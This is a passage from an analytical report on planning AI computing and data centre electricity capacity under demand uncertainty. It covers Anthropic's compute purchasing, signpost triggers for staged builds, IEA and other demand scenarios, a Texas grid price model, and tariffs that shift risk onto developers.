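Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this choice at a conference in December 2025, using the phrase "cone of uncertainty". Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* reports that he didn't know whether Anthropic's revenue in 2026 would be $20 billion or $50 billion, but already had to decide how much computing to buy for 2027. Buying too little would send customers to competitors, and buying too much could bankrupt the company. He also suggested that some other companies were taking too much risk, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025).

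He later gave an extreme example in which Anthropic's revenue would reach $1 trillion in two years if it kept growing tenfold a year from about $10 billion. If Anthropic bought computing to match that forecast and revenue was only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on Earth" that could save it, Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying. Revenue of $800 billion would still mean growth of 8.9x a year, so by his account a fairly small error in the forecast growth rate would ruin the company.

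In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei used a simplified model to explain how demand determines profit. A company pays $100 billion a year for computing and uses half of it to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion. The other half goes to research, and the company makes a profit of $50 billion. Profit rises if demand is higher than expected, because customers use computing that would have gone to research, and falls if demand is lower and more computing goes to research.

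In this model the company breaks even at $100 billion of revenue, a third below its plan. A delay causes a larger loss when growth is faster. If revenue triples every year but arrives a year late, the company takes in $50 billion of revenue and loses $50 billion. If revenue grows tenfold every year, the same delay leaves it with $15 billion of revenue and a loss of $85 billion.

Patel objected that a company may need more computing simply because its competitors are buying it. Amodei agreed that keeping up had some benefit but thought the risk of bankruptcy outweighed it. The invented example leaves out this competition and treats growth as independent of what companies buy. In practice, one company's purchases raise prices for the others and may help it take their customers.

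Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes. That is far more cautious than expected cost would recommend. When a buyer can choose any quantity, the lowest expected cost comes from buying enough for this percentile of demand:

Percentile = profit lost per missing unit ÷ (profit lost per missing unit + loss per unused unit)

Anthropic earned about $2.07 per dollar of computing in the second quarter and $1.72 in the third. If each missing dollar of computing costs it $1.07 or $0.72 of profit and each unused dollar costs it $1, the formula gives the 52nd or the 42nd percentile. This estimate is rough because it ignores other expenses and the value of unused computing to researchers. The 10th percentile would be justified only if an unused dollar did as much harm as $6–10 of lost profit. That makes sense only if unused computing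 could destroy the company and missed sales would just make it smaller.

Demand then exceeded Amodei's range, with third-quarter revenue equivalent to $68 billion a year, well above his upper figure of $50 billion. Anthropic had to add $5 billion of short-term computing in that quarter, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that it returned to an operating loss. The company paid the staged build's extra cost under exponential growth, a higher price for capacity it hadn't reserved, but it kept growing.

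One good outcome doesn't prove the plan was right, since a cautious buyer will usually be short of capacity in a boom. The new commitments will test the plan better, because much of the money will be due even if growth slows.

### Signposts and triggers

The table below lists suggested signposts for a company that has chosen the staged build. The thresholds are starting points based on figures from earlier sections, and each company should adjust them to its own costs.

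| Signpost | Data source | Threshold | Action | Lead time to beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load on the site | Company's own records | 44% of capacity, if load may grow 1.5x a year | Order transformers and design the next building | 2 years |
| AI computing power sold | Epoch AI's quarterly estimates (now growing 2.5x a year) | Growth below 1.5x over a full year | Postpone the next building but keep the land and power | 1–2 years |
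| Hourly price of a GPU | Cloud price lists and rental brokers | Up 20% in six months | Bring server orders forward | about 6 months |
| Hourly price of a GPU | Cloud price lists and rental brokers | Down 30% in six months | Pause server orders | about 6 months |
| Memory supply | Memory makers' quarterly reports | Next year's output mostly sold by August | Reserve chips a year earlier than planned | about 1 year |
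| Size of popular models | Model cards of open-weight models | Parameters fill half the HBM of the site's largest scale-up system | Choose larger systems for the next order | 6–12 months |
| Power per rack | Suppliers' confirmed delivery dates | Racks on offer exceed the next hall's limit | Redesign the hall before construction | 1–2 years |
| AI developers' finances | Anthropic's quarterly reports | Revenue below $1.50 per dollar of computing for two quarters | Build only for customers who guarantee minimum payments | 1–2 years |
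| Cost of borrowing | Interest on data centre debt without a guarantor (8.5% in one 2026 deal) | Above 10% | Delay any stage that needs new loans | Time until the next loan |

Growth in a single quarter can be very misleading. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled in one quarter, a pace that would mean 16-fold growth in a year. Part of that increase came from a switch to more powerful chips, so a company that expanded based on that quarter alone would have been partly extrapolating the switch.

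A full year of data is better but still unreliable. Suppose true sales growth is 2.5x a year, with yearly noise of 0.5 in natural logarithms, the value used earlier for training compute. Measured growth would fall below the 1.5x threshold about 15% of the time, giving a false alarm. If true growth had slowed to 1.2x, measured growth would still be above the threshold about a third of the time. Averaging over two years cuts these error rates to about 7% and 26%, but takes as long as the whole lead time of a building.

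The company should therefore require stronger evidence for actions that are harder to reverse. Pausing server orders does little harm if it turns out to be a mistake, so one signpost is enough to justify it. Giving up a place in the queue for grid power could delay the company by years, so it should first have several signposts that support the move. Even several may be weaker evidence than they appear, because GPU prices, chip sales and borrowing costs can all move together when investors change their minds.

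Someone must also be able to act on a signpost in time. If a trigger comes two months before the last date for ordering transformers and the board takes three months to approve the order, the order will be a month late. The board can avoid this by approving the triggered actions and their budgets when it approves the plan.

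## How power planners handle the same uncertainty

A cloud company that overestimates demand mostly loses its own money. An electric utility has to guess what that company will do and commit to power plants and lines that last for decades. If it guesses wrong, regulators may let it recover some of the cost from households, who had no say in the plan.

Utilities also have less time. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*, note that large AI data centres often arrive within 12–24 months, while new generation and transmission typically take 3–7 years. A utility that waits until a customer starts building will deliver the power years late.

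Developers' requests for grid connections are a poor guide to what they will build. The International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026) reports that requests to connect large loads in Texas grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 in January 2026, compared with the state's record peak demand of 85. About three quarters of the 2024 requests were for data centres. The IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres in the UK could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's peak demand. A developer who doesn't know which utility will connect it first has good reason to apply to several. Even when a data centre does open, its developer has often requested a bigger connection than it needs at first.

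### The IEA's four scenarios

The IEA starts from industry projections of server shipments and varies AI adoption, efficiency and supply bottlenecks. The table gives the 2035 figures from the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* and the growth rates they imply, starting from 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024. The Base Case figure for 2035 is approximate.

| Case | Main assumptions | Data centre use in 2035 (TWh) | Average growth per year |
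|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, and suppliers resolve the bottlenecks | over 1,700 | 14% |
| Base | Current industry projections, with some bottlenecks | about 1,200 | 10% |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI as in the Base Case, but better software, chips and buildings | 970 | 8% |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, weak returns for investors, local delays | about 700 | 5% |

The latest figures hardly change the central case. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centre electricity use at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year, and projects growth of 14% a year to 950 TWh in 2030. The previous edition projected 945 TWh. Use by AI-focused data centres is projected to triple between 2025 and 2030.

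The Lift-Off Case originally reached about three times the 2024 level by 2030, or 1,250 TWh. The IEA now expects it to stay closer to the Base Case until then, because memory, gas turbines and grid connections are scarce. It sees more potential for demand to exceed expectations after 2030.

None of the four cases has exponential growth through to 2035. The Base Case adds about 90 TWh a year until 2030 and about 50 TWh a year from then to 2035. The original Lift-Off Case adds about 140 TWh a year and then about 90 TWh a year over the same periods. A utility that tests its plans against all four cases has therefore tested several versions of a slowdown.

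The Base Case also looks cautious about investment. It implies $3.9 trillion from 2026 to 2030, or $780 billion a year, but Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. The two totals may not cover exactly the same things, but the IEA's central case seems to hold only if spending stops growing soon. Investors could hold spending down, but that isn't an obvious middle scenario.

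### Scenarios to 2050, including a collapse

A gas plant ordered today will still be running after 2035. *Powering the Future of AI* (Hemmati, Oluleye and Charitopoulos, 2026) extends the projections for Europe to 2050. It starts from three forecasts for 2030, in which Europe's data centre capacity grows from 16 gigawatts to 27 (the IEA), 35 (the consultancy McKinsey) or 30 (the market analysts ICIS). It applies seven cases to each forecast, four from the IEA and three pessimistic ones, which gives 21 pathways. Across these pathways, data centres add between 73 and 723 TWh to annual electricity demand by 2050.

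In the pessimistic cases, growth stalls or reverses. Hemmati and colleagues focused on three in which data centre capacity shrinks between 2035 and 2045. Their model minimises power system costs with only five years of foresight, so it builds gas and nuclear plants for demand that later disappears. Closing those plants early would waste the investment. The model keeps about 40 gigawatts more gas capacity than it does without the collapse, and builds less wind, solar and storage. Average electricity costs are €2–4 per megawatt-hour higher, even though peak demand is lower.

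Serving the demand can cost more than that. In the ICIS base pathway, with no collapse, data centres raise the average cost of electricity from €125 to €160 per megawatt-hour in the UK and from €106 to €120 in Germany.

Hemmati and colleagues go too far in suggesting that their 21 pathways capture nearly all plausible market conditions. Average growth across the pathways ranges from 0% to about 9% a year, and the IEA base pathway assumes that growth slows to 2.5% a year after 2040. The researchers also read the IEA's global cases as capacity growth to 2030 of about 21% a year for Lift-Off, 6% for High Efficiency and 3% for Headwinds. The Headwinds figure looks low, because electricity use would have to grow about 9% a year to reach that case's plateau of 700 TWh by 2030.

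A utility also needs to know where the demand will be. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) projects that six large technology companies will use 239–295 TWh in 2030, up from 118 TWh in 2024, depending on whether they expand their sites by 15%, 25% or 35% a year. That range is fairly narrow, but the local effects vary widely. On the paper's index, data centre demand approaches half of generating capacity in Ireland and stays below a tenth in Texas.

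*Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied the IEA's cases to the whole world and found that 10–15% of data centres would still be waiting for a connection in 2030 if local grids kept expanding. Building in places with spare power, and sending computing work there over fibre, could bring more than 95% of the delayed capacity online. This would help developers but make demand harder for local utilities to forecast, because an expected customer may build elsewhere, such as in Canada.

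### Why US projections for 2030 differ

Projections of US data centre demand in 2030 differ by a factor of three. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, published four in *Powering Intelligence* (2024), and McKinsey published a much higher one the same year. The IEA expects demand to grow by 240 TWh, or 130%, from 2024 to 2030.

| Projection | Starting estimate (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) | Growth per year |
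|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, lowest | 152 in 2023 | 196 | 4% |
| EPRI, highest | 152 in 2023 | 404 | 15% |
| IEA Base Case | about 185 in 2024 | about 425 | 15% |
| McKinsey | 147 in 2023 | 606 | 22% |

Most of the spread comes from the growth rate, but forecasters also disagree about past energy use. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 176 TWh for 2023, a fifth more than McKinsey's. It also cites a review of 258 estimates of data centre energy use, which found that methods varied widely in rigour and that many relied on private data nobody else could check.

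Forecasts can also differ in how they convert capacity into energy. Hemmati and colleagues used records from Texas data centres that ran at about 52% of peak load on average, and from British ones that ran at 67%. One gigawatt of peak demand uses 4.6 TWh a year at 52% and 5.9 TWh at 67%, so two forecasters who agree on the peak demand of every data centre could still differ by almost 30% on energy use.

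The low projections have been the least accurate so far. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) puts US data centre electricity use at more than 200 TWh in 2025, already above EPRI's lowest projection for 2030.

### The 2007 forecast that was too high

By contrast, an earlier official forecast was too high. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that servers and data centres had used about 61 TWh in 2006, twice as much as in 2000, and could use more than 100 TWh by 2011 if trends continued. Vercellino and colleagues put actual use at only about 76 TWh even in 2018.

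Computing kept growing, but operators learned to run many virtual servers on one machine and moved work into large, efficient cloud data centres. The agency's report had included scenarios with better efficiency, but its headline number was not based on them.

Electricity use by US data centers grew less than 2% a year from 2006 to 2018. A planner who extended that trend would have expected about 83 TWh in 2023, less than half of the 176 TWh that Vercellino and colleagues report. The IEA's Headwinds Case assumes that efficiency gains will again offset most of the growth in computing, as they did in the early 2010s. That offset lasted only until operators began installing AI servers in large numbers.

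### When demand and supply both arrive at random

Scenarios treat growth as a smooth curve, but a utility sees it as a few large customers arriving on uncertain dates. Crosier and colleagues built a model of this for the Texas grid. It starts with 55 gigawatts of ordinary demand and 8 gigawatts from data centres, at a wholesale price of $30 per megawatt-hour. The price P then adjusts until demand equals supply:

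Supply = I × 1.75 × (1 − P/70) + X × 1.56 × (1 − P/150)²

Here I is what ordinary customers would use at $30, and X is what data centres would use. Both groups cut back as the price rises. Ordinary customers stop buying at $70 and data centres at $150.

If X grows smoothly by 6 gigawatts a year and I by 3% a year, with no new power plants, the price roughly doubles in ten years. Crosier and colleagues then had data centres connect at random, at a rate of about 26 a year and an average size of 225 megawatts. New plants also arrive at random, at rates based mostly on 2015–2025, and add 5.8 gigawatts a year on average. In 1,000 simulations, the average price in 2031 was $33, with a standard deviation of about $6.

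The sizes of the data centres add far more uncertainty to the demand forecast than their dates do. Most Texas projects are small and a few are very large, so the fitted sizes have a standard deviation of 1.54 gigawatts, nearly seven times the average. The model's mean forecast is 36 gigawatts of new data centre demand over six years, with a standard deviation of about 20. If every data centre had the average size, the standard deviation would be about 3. A utility with little time should therefore investigate its largest requests first.

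In the second half of the paper, an investor decides how much effort to put into building power plants. More effort makes it more likely that a plant opens soon, but costs more. The investor earns supply × price. Each new plant adds to the electricity the investor can sell but lowers the price of what they already sell, so they might stop building.

At the starting values, an extra 100 megawatts lowers the price by about 6.6 cents per megawatt-hour. The new plant earns roughly $3,000 an hour, but the lower price cuts the earnings of the existing 63 gigawatts by about $4,200 an hour, so the owner would be worse off even if the plant were free. Growing demand later raises the price and makes building attractive again, until further plants bring the price back down.

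In the simulations, investment falls towards zero while data centre demand is still rising, and the price reaches $46–49 after six years. The same equations give a price of about $50 with no new plants, so this investor's plants do very little to hold prices down.

That result depends heavily on the investor owning every plant in the market. At the starting values, an owner with less than about 70% of the capacity would gain revenue from the extra plant. The six-year horizon also discourages building, because a plant finished in the fifth year is credited with only one year of sales. In this half of the paper, every data centre has the average size, which removes most of the risk that demand won't appear.

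Smaller investors have a different reason to hesitate. If companies build enough plants to keep the price at $30 in 2031, but only half of the expected data centre growth arrives, the same equations give a price of about $21, and every plant loses 29% of its revenue per megawatt-hour. A company and its lenders both know that it can't prevent this by building less, because its competitors may build anyway.

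New supply seems to be responding weakly to rising demand in PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern states and Washington, DC. Its demand forecast for 2028–29 rose by about 2,000 megawatts, but its July 2026 auction attracted only about 525 megawatts of new resources for that year. Crosier and colleagues can't tell how much of this is due to fear of low prices and how much to delays such as the wait for gas turbines, which they estimate at five to seven years.

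The model may also understate how high prices could go. At the 1-gigawatt site in the previous section, raising the price of electricity from $30 to $150 would add only about 10% to the yearly cost, so an owner with customers waiting would probably keep the chips running.

### Making developers show that they are serious

Utilities and regulators can shift more of the cost of uncertainty to the companies that cause it, though they can't remove the uncertainty itself. The first step is to screen connection requests. A Texas law passed in 2025, Senate Bill 6, requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site, and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. The fee is tiny compared with the tens of billions of dollars a site costs, so the disclosure is probably more useful. Screening also burdens honest developers.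 Qu and colleagues report waits of 5–7 years in Northern Virginia and more than a decade in the UK, and a developer facing those waits may need to file several applications to get one connection.

Minimum payments are a stronger test. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a tariff for the utility AEP Ohio that requires new data centres above 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve. The requirement lasts up to 12 years, including a ramp-up period. After the ramp-up, a data centre that reserves 500 megawatts and uses 200 pays for 425. AEP Ohio's list of requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. The capacity customers have agreed to pay for is therefore a much better signpost than the amount they request.

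Technology companies opposed the Ohio tariff, arguing that it discriminated against data centres because other large electricity customers didn't face the same terms. Their objection is reasonable if a factory of the same size would create the same risk. A utility could address it by applying the terms to every large customer whose demand is equally uncertain.

### Connecting sooner in exchange for flexibility

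A flexible connection lets the utility cut a customer's supply when the grid is short of power, so the customer can connect before the utility has built enough capacity for the worst hour of the year. In August 2025 Google signed agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce its machine-learning work during shortages.

Flexibility is a good bargain for a developer who gets connected a year earlier, as long as the contract limits the hours of interruption. Developers object that idle chips are expensive. Based on the site costs in the previous section, a gigawatt of idle servers costs about $0.9 million an hour, roughly ten times the price of the electricity they would have used. Fifty hours of interruption a year would therefore cost about $45 million, whereas a year with a finished building and no power would cost $1.4 billion.

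Some developers generate their own power instead. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has permits for about 360 megawatts of gas turbines in addition to its grid connection, according to Xie and colleagues. Developers that do this bear the risk of stranded plants. The IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas plants has to build 30–70% extra capacity to cover breakdowns and swings in load.

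### Building supply in stages

A utility can also add capacity in stages and ask the customer to pay for each one. Meta announced its Hyperion campus in Louisiana at 2 gigawatts and later expanded the plan to 5. Xie and colleagues report that state regulators approved three gas plants totaling about 2.26 gigawatts, plus up to 1.5 gigawatts of solar, and that Meta's contract covers the revenue the utility needs from them. The gas plants roughly match the first plan, so the larger campus would need more supply, which gives regulators another chance to check whether the demand is real.

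Consumer advocates objected that Meta's contract lasts 15 years, while gas plants can run for 30 or more. If the utility spreads the cost of a plant evenly over 30 years, half the cost is still unpaid when the contract ends. Other customers would have to cover that half if Meta left and nobody replaced it. A longer contract or an exit payment would reduce the risk to those customers, but would also make the site less attractive to Meta.

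### Who pays when the whole market gets tighter

Contracts with individual data centres don't protect other customers from higher wholesale prices. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in future years, and customers bear the cost. Crosier and colleagues report that PJM's independent market monitor attributed 40% of the costs in the December 2025 auction to data centres that hadn't opened yet. If some of those data centres never open, households will have paid part of the cost of a forecasting error.

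Developers can point to evidence that demand growth has lowered bills. Crosier and colleagues cite a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle, which found that real electricity prices fell from 2019 to 2024 in the states where demand grew most. A study by EPRI and the software company Watershed estimated that data centres modestly reduced household rates between 2015 and 2024. Both results are plausible where a grid has spare capacity, because more customers then share its fixed costs.

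Crosier and colleagues reply that those years are a poor guide to a period of shortage. The EPRI and Watershed researchers themselves warn that supply constraints could reverse their result, and the IEA also expects that the effect on prices will depend on whether a system has spare supply. The consumer advocates' case is therefore stronger in PJM, where new supply is falling behind the demand forecast, than in a region with underused power plants.
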